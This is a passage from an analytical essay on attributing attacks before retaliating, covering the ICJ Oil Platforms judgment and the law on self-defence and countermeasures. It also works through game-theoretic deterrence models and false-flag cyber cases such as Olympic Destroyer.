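Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. The United States answered that its imagery showed no Iraqi launcher on Fao and that its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf. The two sides' experts also disagreed about whether a Silkworm could fly a curved path. If it could, its direction overhead would reveal little about where it came from.

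The Court did not settle any of this. It had to decide only whether the United States had proved that Iran fired the missile, not whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it.

Khamenei's threat was a good reason to suspect Iran before anyone examined the facts of the attack, but the Court wanted evidence linking Iran to this particular missile. A government that presumes its enemy's guilt from past threats and attacks would have little other evidence to offer a court.

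### The mine

On 14 April 1988 the American warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in international waters about 60 miles east of Bahrain, injuring ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked the Salman and Nasr platforms as part of Operation Praying Mantis, a larger action that also destroyed two Iranian frigates and other naval vessels and aircraft.

The evidence against Iran was better this time. Belgian, Dutch and American crews searched the area and found moored mines whose serial numbers matched those on other Iranian mines, including some aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian ship American forces had boarded the year before. Iran admitted the ship was carrying mines but said it was only transporting them. It denied laying the mine that hit the *Roberts* and again suggested that Iraq was responsible.

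The Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both countries were laying mines during the war, so showing that Iran had laid other mines did not prove that it had laid this one.

Serial numbers, like the torpedo parts recovered after the *Cheonan* sank, show who made a weapon but not who used it. The match with the *Iran Ajr* is stronger evidence of who laid the mines, because the mines it carried were on an Iranian ship. For Iraq to have been responsible, it would have had to lay its own mine near the Iranian ones or obtain Iranian mines, both of which were possible but seem unlikely.

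### How sure a court must be

The United States bore the burden of proof because it had used force and claimed that an Iranian attack justified it. The Court's critics complain that it never said how strong the proof had to be, but few object to its placing the burden on the United States.

Rosalyn Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, agreed that Iran's claim should fail but criticised her colleagues' handling of the evidence. They had called it "insufficient" without stating a standard for sufficiency. They gave 15 paragraphs to the confused evidence about the missile and one to the evidence about the mine, which she thought "on any test rather weighty". She also could not tell whether they had rejected indirect evidence in principle or only found it too weak in this case. Judges Hisashi Owada and Thomas Buergenthal also raised concerns about the missing standard.

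James Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, tried to work out the standard from the Court's language. He distinguished four that international tribunals have used:

- prima facie evidence, which merely points towards a claim;
- a preponderance of evidence, which makes the claim more likely than not;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes it substantially more likely than not;
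- proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves it virtually indisputable.

He concluded that the Court had probably applied the third, because the serial numbers would have met a lower standard and he found no sign that the judges wanted near-certainty. This is plausible, although it is odd that the Court rejected evidence as "not conclusive" if it did not require conclusive proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the Court's own cases.

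The difference matters to anyone who must set a threshold in advance. In the earlier example, a clue left a 75 percent chance that country A was the attacker. That evidence would satisfy a preponderance standard but might well fail a clear and convincing one.

Green wants the Court to adopt one explicit standard of proof for whether an armed attack occurred and who carried it out. A state under attack would then know what it would later have to prove, and a state with a weak case would find it harder to claim that its evidence was sufficient. He thinks "clear and convincing evidence" is about right, because a balance of probabilities is too low a standard for starting a war and proof beyond reasonable doubt is unrealistic for a country under attack. The Court became less consistent in its next self-defence case, *DRC v. Uganda* (2005). On Green's reading, it required convincing evidence of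 Ugandan attacks in the eastern Congo, but for an airborne operation at Kitona, in the same country, it asked only whether Uganda was more likely than not to be responsible.

Higgins noted general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence. Green replies that the charge in these cases is always the same, because self-defence requires an armed attack. His fixed standard would work well as a legal minimum, and a government could still require more certainty before a nuclear strike than before shelling an empty platform.

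### Why the right culprit would not have been enough

The Court also concluded that, even if Iran had done everything the United States alleged, the American case would still have failed for reasons unrelated to attribution.

Self-defence requires an armed attack, which the Court treats as one of the gravest uses of force. It found that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed specifically at the *Sea Isle City*. Another ship the United States cited, the *Texaco Caribbean*, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. The Court found that the incidents before October 1987, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, though it accepted that mining a single warship might be enough.

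The response must also be necessary and proportionate. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the judges that attacking them had not been necessary. The fact that one platform was attacked as a "target of opportunity" also counted against the United States. The first strike might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an Iranian attack, but Operation Praying Mantis was disproportionate to a mine that damaged one ship and killed nobody.

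The United States argued that it had acted in good faith and deserved some discretion in judging what its security required. The ICJ replied that the test of necessity is "strict and objective".

According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), the judges voted 14 to 2 that the exception for security interests did not justify the strikes. Iran still received nothing, because the attacks had interrupted no commerce that the treaty protected. The Reshadat platforms had been out of production because of Iraqi attacks, and an American embargo had stopped the oil trade between the two countries before the second strike. An American counter-claim over Iran's alleged attacks on shipping failed because none of the ships was travelling between the two countries.

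Some critics argued that once the Court had found that the strikes did not breach the treaty, it should have left aside the unnecessary question of whether self-defence excused them. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, report that the judges divided over this, with Buergenthal opposed to the ruling on force and Bruno Simma in favour of a fuller one. *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the Court should not have taken up the issue as it did and that it treated self-defence inadequately. The objection weakens the judgment as a precedent, but it remains one of very few in which a court has examined a state's evidence for striking back.

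### Three legal grounds for a response

A state usually needs a legal ground to respond to an attack by acting inside another country. It normally needs none to block hostile traffic at the edge of its own network, because doing so breaches no duty to another state.

| Ground | What must be true | Must the responder know who attacked? | Can it justify armed force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack has occurred or, in the view of some states, is imminent; the response is necessary and proportionate | Yes, to choose a lawful target | Yes |
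| Countermeasure | The target state has broken international law and still owes a remedy | Yes, and it must be a state | No |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest, and no other means will protect it | No | Generally not |

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter provides for self-defence and requires a state to report its action to the Security Council immediately. The United States wrote to the Council on the day of each strike. Self-defence allows a state to stop an attack and prevent it from continuing. A state may not lawfully use force solely as punishment, even if it has correctly identified the attacker.

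*Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* argues that an armed attack gives rise to the right of self-defence, whoever carried it out. On that view, a state could act against an armed group abroad without proving that a government had sent it. This would make attribution easier for a country in India's position when it strikes the group, but it would not justify bombing the army of a government whose role remains unproven.

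Countermeasures might include disrupting a government's computers or suspending a treaty. The rules for them come largely from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A victim may take countermeasures only to make the responsible state stop its wrongful act or repair the harm. They must be temporary, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

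Before acting, the victim normally has to call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, notify it of the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate. In an emergency, the victim may skip the notice if waiting would prevent it from protecting its rights. This exception suits cyber operations, in which an intruder who receives a warning can move to another server within minutes. But skipping the notice also removes a check on the victim's own mistakes, because a wrongly accused state loses the chance to explain itself before it is harmed.

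Necessity could apply if an unknown intruder were shutting down a country's power grid through a server in a neutral state. The victim could disable the server without knowing who controls it, if there were no other way to save the grid. The victim must not seriously harm an essential interest of the neutral state, and it cannot rely on necessity if it helped create the danger. Even if necessity applies, the victim may owe compensation. Japan relies on necessity for operations against foreign servers under its 2025 law.

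The peril must be real, but the Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty about what would have happened next, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger. The plea is therefore useful for interception when the attacker is unknown. It cannot support retaliation, since harming a suspect does not stop the emergency unless the suspect's systems are causing it.

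### When the mistake is honest

A state that chooses countermeasures acts at its own risk. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit hosted by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, explains that if the state misjudges who attacked it, its response may itself be wrongful, even if it sincerely believed the evidence. The International Law Commission's list of circumstances that excuse a breach does not include mistake.

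The law on self-defence is less settled. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021), about the airliner Iran shot down in 2020, considers whether an honest mistake should excuse a state or whether the mistake must also be reasonable. A stricter rule would excuse no mistakes. According to Hernández Páez's *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (2024), the law of state responsibility does not appear to address the consequences of such errors, even though states have unintentionally broken international law in many cases.

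In the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, an early example that RMLNLU Law Review also discusses, a Russian fleet sailing to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea because its officers thought Japanese torpedo boats were among them. An international commission found that no torpedo boats had been there, and most of its members considered the firing unjustified. Russia paid compensation. The incident suggests that a sincere error did not remove the duty to pay, though it predates the UN Charter by four decades.

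Supporters of a reasonable-mistake rule point out that people under attack have to act on what they know. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert statement of how international law applies to cyber operations, says that a state's decision to use self-defence should be judged by the information available at the time. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for the mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree.

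Opponents rely on the wording of Article 51, which gives the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and on the Court's strict and objective test. However, the *Oil Platforms* judgment does not settle the argument, because the United States insisted that it had been right about Iran and never claimed to have made a reasonable mistake.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively favours a narrow excuse for honest and reasonable errors in on-the-spot defence, when there is no time to deliberate. This seems the best compromise, because a ship's captain with seconds to decide cannot investigate. The excuse would not have covered the attacks on the platforms, which came three and four days after the incidents that prompted them. If a wider excuse made mistaken strikes fully lawful, an innocent country that suffered one might have no right to defend itself against the next.

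### A false flag, worked through

CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* applies these rules to a deliberate deception. State A wants its rival, State C, to suffer retaliation, so A's intelligence service attacks the power grid of State B with malware built from code, tools and methods that point to C. The attack causes local blackouts and disables some online government services for about a week. B's own intelligence sources also implicate C. B publicly accuses C and launches a cyber operation that cuts power across all of C.

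A has violated B's sovereignty and the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. C might expect A to answer for the second attack as well, since A planned it. International law can hold one state responsible for another's act in three situations:

- It knowingly aids or assists the other state. B did not know what A was doing, so CCDCOE finds no relationship of assistance.
- It directs and controls the other state. A had no such power over B.
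- It coerces the other state. B was free not to retaliate.

Nor is it a separate violation to trick another state into attacking someone. A therefore owes C nothing for the blackout.

State B's operation against State C was not a lawful countermeasure, because C had committed no wrong against B. B's belief that C was guilty makes no difference, even though State A had gone to great trouble to create that belief. CCDCOE adds that B gave no notice and did not offer to negotiate. The operation's legality would have been doubtful even if C had been guilty, because B responded to local blackouts by causing a national one and seems to have acted to punish.

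B could try to recover from A whatever it has to pay C, as part of the damage from A's original attack. But B would have to persuade a judge that its own choice to retaliate did not break the chain of causation. C, which knows that B attacked it, could lawfully take countermeasures against B until B made amends.

The result is hard on B, but the alternative would leave C without electricity and with no claim against A or B. The weakness is that A escapes responsibility for the harm it intended. But a government that plans a false flag has more to fear from exposure than from extra legal liability for the war it tries to cause.

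### What governments say about evidence

Several governments have published positions on how sure a victim must be before it responds to a cyber operation. Their statements in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* mostly set a lower standard of certainty than a court might.

Canada's 2022 position requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the accused state was responsible. The Czech Republic said in 2024 that the victim must be reasonable in its assessment and establish attribution with "sufficient certainty". Neither state accepts that a victim must publish its evidence to justify a countermeasure, and Canada adds that the victim need not give the level of detail a judicial process would require. Intelligence services have an interest in keeping this evidence secret, because publishing how they identified one intruder helps others avoid detection.

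A state that later defends itself before a tribunal still bears the burden of proof. CCDCOE says tribunals tend to ask for clear and convincing evidence, although the standard is unsettled. A government could therefore satisfy its own published test when it acts and lose the case years later. Canada's wording might mean that reasonable grounds make a mistaken countermeasure lawful, or only that a responsible government should not act without such grounds. The second reading fits better with the rule that a state acts at its own risk.

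Brazil was more cautious in 2021. It questioned whether all the Commission's rules on countermeasures had become binding custom, and wanted more discussion of whether such measures were lawful at all. It noted that attackers can disguise themselves, that poorer countries may be unable to check an accusation, and that the speed of cyber operations makes escalation more likely. These are good reasons to distrust a low threshold, especially for a country that is more likely to be wrongly accused than to accuse others.

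Governments are more willing to relax the duty to give notice. Austria accepts that it may not apply to urgent countermeasures. Denmark says that notice may not always be feasible in cyber operations, and Costa Rica would drop the procedural steps whenever they would defeat the purpose of the response. The Czech Republic also allows an exception for urgent cases but insists that the victim must still be able to attribute the act, because attackers can fake their identity. The Czech rule is sounder because urgency does not help establish who attacked.

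Denmark says a victim may take countermeasures only while the other state's illegal acts continue. If attribution takes two months, the intrusion may have ended long before then. The victim can still press for reparation, but there is no longer an emergency to justify skipping the notice.

### Authority granted in advance

A government cannot avoid responsibility for a strike by delegating the decision. Under the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for the actions of its armed forces, intelligence services and other organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an American commander in 1960 had mistaken a communications failure for a nuclear attack and bombed the Soviet Union, the United States would have been responsible, whether or not he had followed Eisenhower's procedure.

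A government also cannot create a legal right to strike by announcing in advance whom it will blame. Kennedy declared that he would regard a missile from Cuba as a Soviet attack, and Modi's government declared that it would treat terrorism as an act of war. In court, each government would still have had to prove that the attack met the legal test and that the state it blamed was responsible. The Furtherance instructions called for attacking China after a Soviet strike without requiring anyone to believe that China had attacked, so the United States could not even have claimed an honest mistake.

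The same applies to software. A machine is not a legal person, so it cannot bear responsibility. When an army or intelligence service deploys an automatic responder, its actions are part of the state's conduct. If a defective program sank a foreign ship, the state would be in much the same position as if an officer had given the wrong order.

The state might plead force majeure if a hostile power had hacked the program. This excuse covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to obey the law. A state cannot use it if it contributed to the situation or accepted the risk. A government that lets a program retaliate over a network full of hostile intruders would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen deception.

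A reasonable-mistake defence would be hard to apply to a program, which has no honest belief to assess. Judges would have to look instead at the people who designed, tested and activated it. They might ask whether the tests had included false-flag attacks, how the designers chose the threshold, and whether anyone had checked that the original suspicions were still accurate. The government also could not easily claim that it had no time to deliberate if it had chosen to automate a response that could have waited.

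Preparing to strike back can itself be unlawful. Austria's 2024 position rejects planting hidden destructive code ("logic bombs") in another state's networks before that state has committed any wrong. A program that needs such advance access to respond within seconds may therefore depend on an unlawful act committed months before the attack.

The notice rule is easier to build into a program. The program could send an accusation and wait, or ask an official to decide whether the case is urgent enough to skip notice. It could also preserve the evidence it acted on. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States submitted a statement that a witness had signed ten years after the missile passed overhead, and the statement's two language versions differed. A complete record made at the time would be more useful to a judge, though it might also show that the program had attacked the wrong country.

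## A model of committing in advance to retaliate

The judges in *Oil Platforms* asked whether the United States had enough evidence for strikes it had already carried out. In their 2020 model, Baliga and colleagues ask how much evidence a defender should require before retaliating when potential attackers anticipate its choice, and whether the defender gains by committing to a standard in advance. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the mathematics applies to any attack when the attacker's identity is uncertain.

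### The players and the payoffs

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack, which it either takes or lets pass. The defender sees only a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the incident, such as the servers involved, the systems targeted and the style of any malicious code. If the signal is "business as usual", the defender never retaliates. Any other signal may come from an attack, but it may also be a false alarm or point to the wrong party.

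The payoffs are as follows:

- An attacker gains x by attacking. It loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it is guilty.
- The defender loses K when somebody attacks it.
- If the defender retaliates against the guilty party, it gains y, which is less than K. The gain might come from stopping an attack still under way, from a reputation for hitting back, or from satisfying an angry public.
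- If it retaliates against an innocent party, it gets y − 1, which is a loss because y is below 1.

Each player knows its own x or y, while the others know only how likely the various values are.

Suppose the signal leaves a probability β that a given suspect is guilty. The defender's expected gain from striking that suspect is

βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

The defender therefore strikes only if y exceeds 1 − β, the probability that the suspect is innocent. If y is 1/4, the defender needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the suspect is guilty.

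A potential attacker compares x with its chance of facing retaliation if it attacks minus its chance if it does not. A country that expects the defender to blame it even if it does not attack has little reason to hold back.

The defender calculates β using Bayes' rule, so β depends on how often each suspect attacks, which in turn depends on how often the defender retaliates. Baliga and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, a set of attack and retaliation rates at which no player would gain by changing only their own.

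### How one aggressive suspect gives the others cover

In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the attackers. Iran's y is 1/4, so it must be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. It misses a third of each country's attacks. The remaining Israeli attacks all produce signal 1, while the remaining Saudi attacks are split evenly between signal 1 and signal 2. There are no false alarms.

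In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Signal 2 can only follow a Saudi attack. After signal 1, the probability that Israel attacked is 76 percent, which is just high enough for Iran to retaliate, so Iran retaliates after either signal.

Iran then improves its sensors and stops missing Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones produce signal 2 and so look Saudi. At the old attack rates, the probability that signal 2 means Saudi Arabia is now only 38 percent. Iran is no longer willing to retaliate after signal 2, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks produce signal 1, which lowers the probability that signal 1 means Israel to 62 percent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

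Saudi Arabia's extra attacks gave Israel cover. Whenever one suspect attacks more, the defender has more reason to blame it and less reason to blame the others, so they can attack at less risk. But blame depends on relative attack rates, so if all the suspects doubled their attacks, none would gain cover from the others. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018, which concentrated on Russia and China. Neglecting other attackers encourages them, and their attacks then make it harder to blame Russia or China.

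### How a better clue can lead to more attacks

In the paper's Example 2, there is a single attacker, which always has an opportunity to attack. A clue appears in three quarters of rounds with an attack and, as a false alarm, in one quarter of rounds without one. The attacker's x is 1/3. The defender's y is 1/2, so it retaliates only if it is more than 50 percent sure it was attacked, and it never retaliates without a clue.

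If the attacker never attacked, every clue would be a false alarm and the defender would ignore it, which would make attacking safe. If it always attacked, the defender would retaliate after every clue and attacking would not be worthwhile. So each side has to act at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. When the attacker attacks with probability p, the probability of guilt after a clue is 3p/(1 + 2p). The defender is indifferent when this equals 1/2, which happens when p is 1/4. The defender retaliates after two thirds of clues, so attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which cancels its gain.

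Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses. It finds the code in a quarter of attacks and never in a quiet round. Half of attacks still produce only the old clue, which is now weaker evidence because an attack might have revealed the code instead. The probability of guilt after the old clue alone is now 2p/(1 + p), which reaches 1/2 only when p is 1/3. Retaliating whenever the defender finds the code doesn't deter the attacker, because attacking then raises the risk of retaliation by only 1/4. The attack probability therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

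The new clue reduces wrongful strikes from 12.5 percent of rounds to 5.6 percent. But the defender is still worse off overall if K is more than 1/2, which must be true here because K exceeds y.

Other improvements in attribution never weaken deterrence. These include reducing false alarms, and detecting more attacks if the defender can also tell who carried them out.

A defender that could commit in advance would also benefit from the new clue. Before discovering the code, it could deter every attack by promising to retaliate after slightly more than two thirds of clues. With the code, it could deter every attack by promising to retaliate whenever the code appeared and after slightly more than a third of the other clues, which would halve the number of wrongful strikes. But if nobody attacks, every clue is a false alarm and every strike hits an innocent party. A leader who understood this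 would want to break the promise each time a clue appeared.

### What the defender should commit to

Example 3 shows a good promise for a defender who cannot deter every attack. It has three signals and a single attacker, who has an opportunity to attack in half of all rounds.

| Signal | Probability after an attack | Probability without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1/6 | 1/2 |
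| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Telling | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The attacker's x is either 1/4 or 1, with equal probability. The defender's y is either 1/5 or 3/5, also with equal probability, and K is 1.

Without commitment, the attacker takes every opportunity to attack, so the probability of guilt is 50 percent after the ambiguous signal and 75 percent after the telling one. When y is 3/5, the defender retaliates if that probability is above 40 percent, so it retaliates after both signals. When y is 1/5, the threshold is 80 percent, so it never retaliates. An attack therefore adds only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6 to the attacker's risk of retaliation, which is too little to deter it.

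The best commitment is never to retaliate after the ambiguous signal and to retaliate three quarters of the time after the telling one. An attack then adds (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4 to the risk of retaliation, just enough to deter an attacker whose x is 1/4. Nothing deters an attacker whose x is 1, because even certain retaliation after the telling signal would add only 1/3. Retaliation after the ambiguous signal deters nobody, because that signal is equally likely with or without an attack.

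In Baliga and colleagues' model, commitment halves the probability of an attack, from 1 to 1/2 when the attacker has an opportunity, or from 1/2 to 1/4 in any given round. They report 1 without commitment and 1/4 with it, but the first figure is per opportunity and the second is per round.

They also prove that, in general, no attacker attacks more often under the best commitment than it would without one. By the same theorem, for every attacker there is at least one signal after which the defender retaliates at least as often as it would without the commitment.

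That does not justify retaliating harder after every signal. Some signals barely distinguish one suspect from another, so retaliating after them deters little and often hits the wrong party. And as attacks become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Baliga and colleagues make this objection to a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory.

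The defender gains most by threatening a suspect whose attacks are easy to attribute and who is already close to being deterred. This is not always the most aggressive suspect, since a country determined to attack whatever happens will not be swayed by a slightly higher risk of retaliation.

### Predelegation as a form of commitment

A leader who would prefer not to retaliate once an attack is over needs a way to commit to retaliating in advance. Baliga and colleagues mention predelegation and doctrines that commanders would be punished for violating. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a policy essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, adds declarations, treaties and standing military orders.

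Predelegation can commit a government in two ways. The leader can give orders that the commander must follow, or can leave the decision to a commander who is more willing to retaliate. The table compares these two ways using the numbers from Example 3. Its last column extends the example to a commander whose y is always 3/5, while the leader's y still varies.

| | Leader decides afterwards | Leader commits to the best rule | Resolute commander decides |
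|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after the ambiguous signal | Half the time | Never | Never |
| Retaliation after the telling signal | Half the time | Three quarters of the time | Always |
| Attack probability per opportunity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wrongful strikes, as a share of rounds | 12.5% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Share of strikes that hit an innocent party | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Leader's expected loss per round | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.275 |

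The resolute commander achieves most of the benefit without detailed orders. Deterrence makes attacks rarer, so after the ambiguous signal he is only 25 percent sure that the attacker is guilty, and he does not retaliate. But he retaliates after every telling signal, which is more often than deterrence requires, and he hits an innocent party as often as the uncommitted leader did.

With either arrangement, half of the strikes are wrongful, though everyone applies the rule correctly. The rule deters attacks only because the defender follows it in all cases, including when the leader would find the evidence too weak. A 50 percent chance of guilt would not meet even the preponderance standard in court, so a government that followed the best rule in this example would regularly commit itself to strikes it could not justify legally.

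The best rule also forbids retaliation after the ambiguous signal, and predelegation does not guarantee that restraint. Eisenhower's instructions, for example, permitted retaliation but did not require it. Such permission commits a government only as far as its commanders are willing to use it. A program would follow both parts of the rule exactly, including the requirement to strike on even odds.

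Baliga and colleagues note that their probabilities can also represent the intensity of a response. Instead of giving the odd-sounding order to retaliate three quarters of the time, a military could order a weaker strike.

### Signalling, voting and unseen attackers

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender that can make claims about its ability to retaliate but cannot prove them. Demonstrating a cyber weapon reveals the software flaw it exploits, which the target can then repair. The attacker therefore has to judge the defender's strength from claims that a weak defender could make just as easily.

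Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's 2019 draft, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, includes the proofs and worked numerical examples. The defender never tells the whole truth in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim, a weak defender would sometimes gain by posing as a strong one, or a strong defender by posing as a weak one. Partly truthful claims can still help the defender. In one example, they lower the probability of attack from 77.2 to 71.5 percent and the defender's expected loss from 0.36 to 0.298.

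In another example, the defender gains by attracting attacks. The attack probability rises from 26 to 72.9 percent, while the defender's expected loss falls from 0.26 to 0.249. More attacks mean fewer wrongful strikes, and most of the additional attacks come when the defender is strong and gains most from hitting back. The example is a useful warning that fewer attacks do not always leave the defender better off. It is a poor basis for policy, though, because the defender accepts nearly three times as many attacks for a gain of about 0.01, which a small error in estimating the payoffs could eliminate.

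Voting offers a different way to limit wrongful strikes. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that owns its weapons jointly and announces in advance how many members must vote to retaliate. Each member votes on its own evidence. In simulations with four members, equal votes performed best and giving one member the whole decision performed worst. A majority was usually the best threshold.

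Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four members, deciding alone, would retaliate after 80 percent of real attacks and 20 percent of false ones. If three of the four must agree, the coalition retaliates after 82 percent of real attacks but only 2.7 percent of false ones. Requiring all four to agree cuts false retaliation to 0.16 percent but leaves more than half of real attacks unanswered.

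Aambø assumes that the members' errors are independent but acknowledges that this is highly unlikely. Allies share intelligence, so one convincing forgery could mislead all of them. Four copies of the same program wouldn't offer much protection either.

All these models also assume a known list of suspects. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) drops that assumption and asks more generally whether to strike a located party when unseen others may be watching. Those others might attack the striker, help it, or strike the same target. Dam calculates the highest probability of such interference at which the choice that is best without it is still guaranteed to be best. This limit is always below one half, unless the alternative is certain destruction. In an example with a known aggressor and two further rounds, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice, whatever else one believes,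 only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 44.5 percent. With 200 further rounds, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

Dam allows for worst-case beliefs about what unseen parties might do, so a defender who knows something about them can accept a higher chance of interference. But if any model's fixed list of possible attackers omits the real one, Bayes' rule divides that attacker's share of the blame among the listed parties.

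### Where the assumptions are weakest

In the 2020 model, the defender never attacks first, and nobody strikes back when it retaliates. The model therefore omits escalation, which is what a government has most reason to fear from a wrongful strike. In the policy essay, Baliga and colleagues imagine such an escalation, which begins when Iranian agents steal American fighter plans through a Chinese server. The United States blames China and disables its military networks, China attacks the power grid around Washington, and an American missile then kills two dozen Chinese coders.

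Example 3 assumes that a wrongful strike is as bad as an attack. One way to include escalation is to treat the wrongful strike as worse. If it is 3.6 times as bad as an attack, the committed rule is no better than never retaliating. This limit would be lower if the model also counted the escalation that correct strikes might cause. A mistaken cyber operation that disables a few servers might stay below the limit, but mistakenly bombing a nuclear power would not.

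Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, because a country that cannot tell who struck it may not hit back. That is possible for covert cyber operations, but Pakistan knew who had bombed it in May 2025.

The absence of escalation from the model also matters for the finding that adding a more destructive weapon to the arsenal always improves deterrence, while adding a weaker one can undermine it. A defender that is unsure who attacked is tempted to use the weaker weapon, so attackers have less to fear. On this reasoning, a commander's orders should sometimes exclude mild responses. But mild responses are the easiest to survive, apologise for and reverse if the commander strikes the wrong country.

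The model assumes that retaliation is worthwhile once the culprit is certain, so it cannot explain Syria's silence after the bombing of its reactor, the case Edwards used.

The model's defender also knows exactly how often each signal appears with and without an attack. No government has such figures for a first nuclear strike or a new kind of malware. Suppose that in Example 3 the telling signal actually appears in a third of rounds without an attack, instead of a sixth. If attackers know this, the committed rule no longer deters those whose x is 1/4, because the defender now hits them so often when they are innocent that attacking adds only 1/8 to their probability of being hit.

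Finally, attackers must know the rule and believe it. If the defender in Example 3 adopts the best rule but keeps it secret, the attacker still attacks at every opportunity. The defender's expected loss is 0.446 per round, slightly worse than the 0.425 it would suffer by deciding after each attack whether to retaliate. Johnson's secret Furtherance instructions had the same defect. But publishing the rule makes a false-flag attack easier. The commitment theorem does not cover that danger because it assumes that the link between each attacker and its signals is fixed.

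## Striking back in cyberspace: United States delegations and Japan's 2025 law

Baliga and colleagues assume that each attacker leaves a fixed pattern of evidence. But in computer networks, intruders choose which servers to work through and what code to leave behind, so they can look like somebody else, sometimes without trying. American presidents have still granted much advance authority to act against foreign computers, and Japan passed a law in 2025 that grants some too.

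### Solar Sunrise and the Winter Olympics

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems through a flaw in the Solaris operating system. The systems were unclassified, but the armed forces relied on them for logistics, administration and accounting. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed three sites to United Nations weapons inspectors (National Security Archive, 2023).

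Investigators followed part of the trail to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Bill Clinton that the attacks might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps from Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

The case, known as Solar Sunrise, took three weeks to solve. Agents used a court-ordered wiretap to help identify two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and searched their homes on 25 February. Both confessed in front of their parents, according to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive. An older teenager in Israel had guided them.

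The clues against Iraq were real, since the traffic passed through Emirnet and Iraq had a reason to disrupt the deployment. But the attacks had also appeared to come from Harvard and from colleges in Utah and Texas, which nobody suspected. Emirnet stood out because officials already had Iraq in mind. In the second week of February, an officer with standing authority to answer an Iraqi cyberattack would have had a motive and a route that pointed to Iraq, even though Iraq was not responsible.

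On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi, and took the Games' website offline, which stopped visitors from printing their tickets. Unlike the teenagers twenty years earlier, the attacker tried to frame someone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that within days, researchers around the world had variously blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

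Kaspersky, a Russian security company, nearly made the same mistake. Programs carry traces of the software used to build them, and a combination of these traces can work like a fingerprint. The fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer matched earlier malware by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and matched no other file known to Kaspersky. But researchers who visited one of the affected sites in South Korea found that the motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus. They checked the fingerprint by hand and discovered that somebody had forged it, since it did not match the code it was attached to.

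In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) links the Olympic attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also alleges the hackers wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus. No court has yet tested these accusations, but they fit what Kaspersky found.

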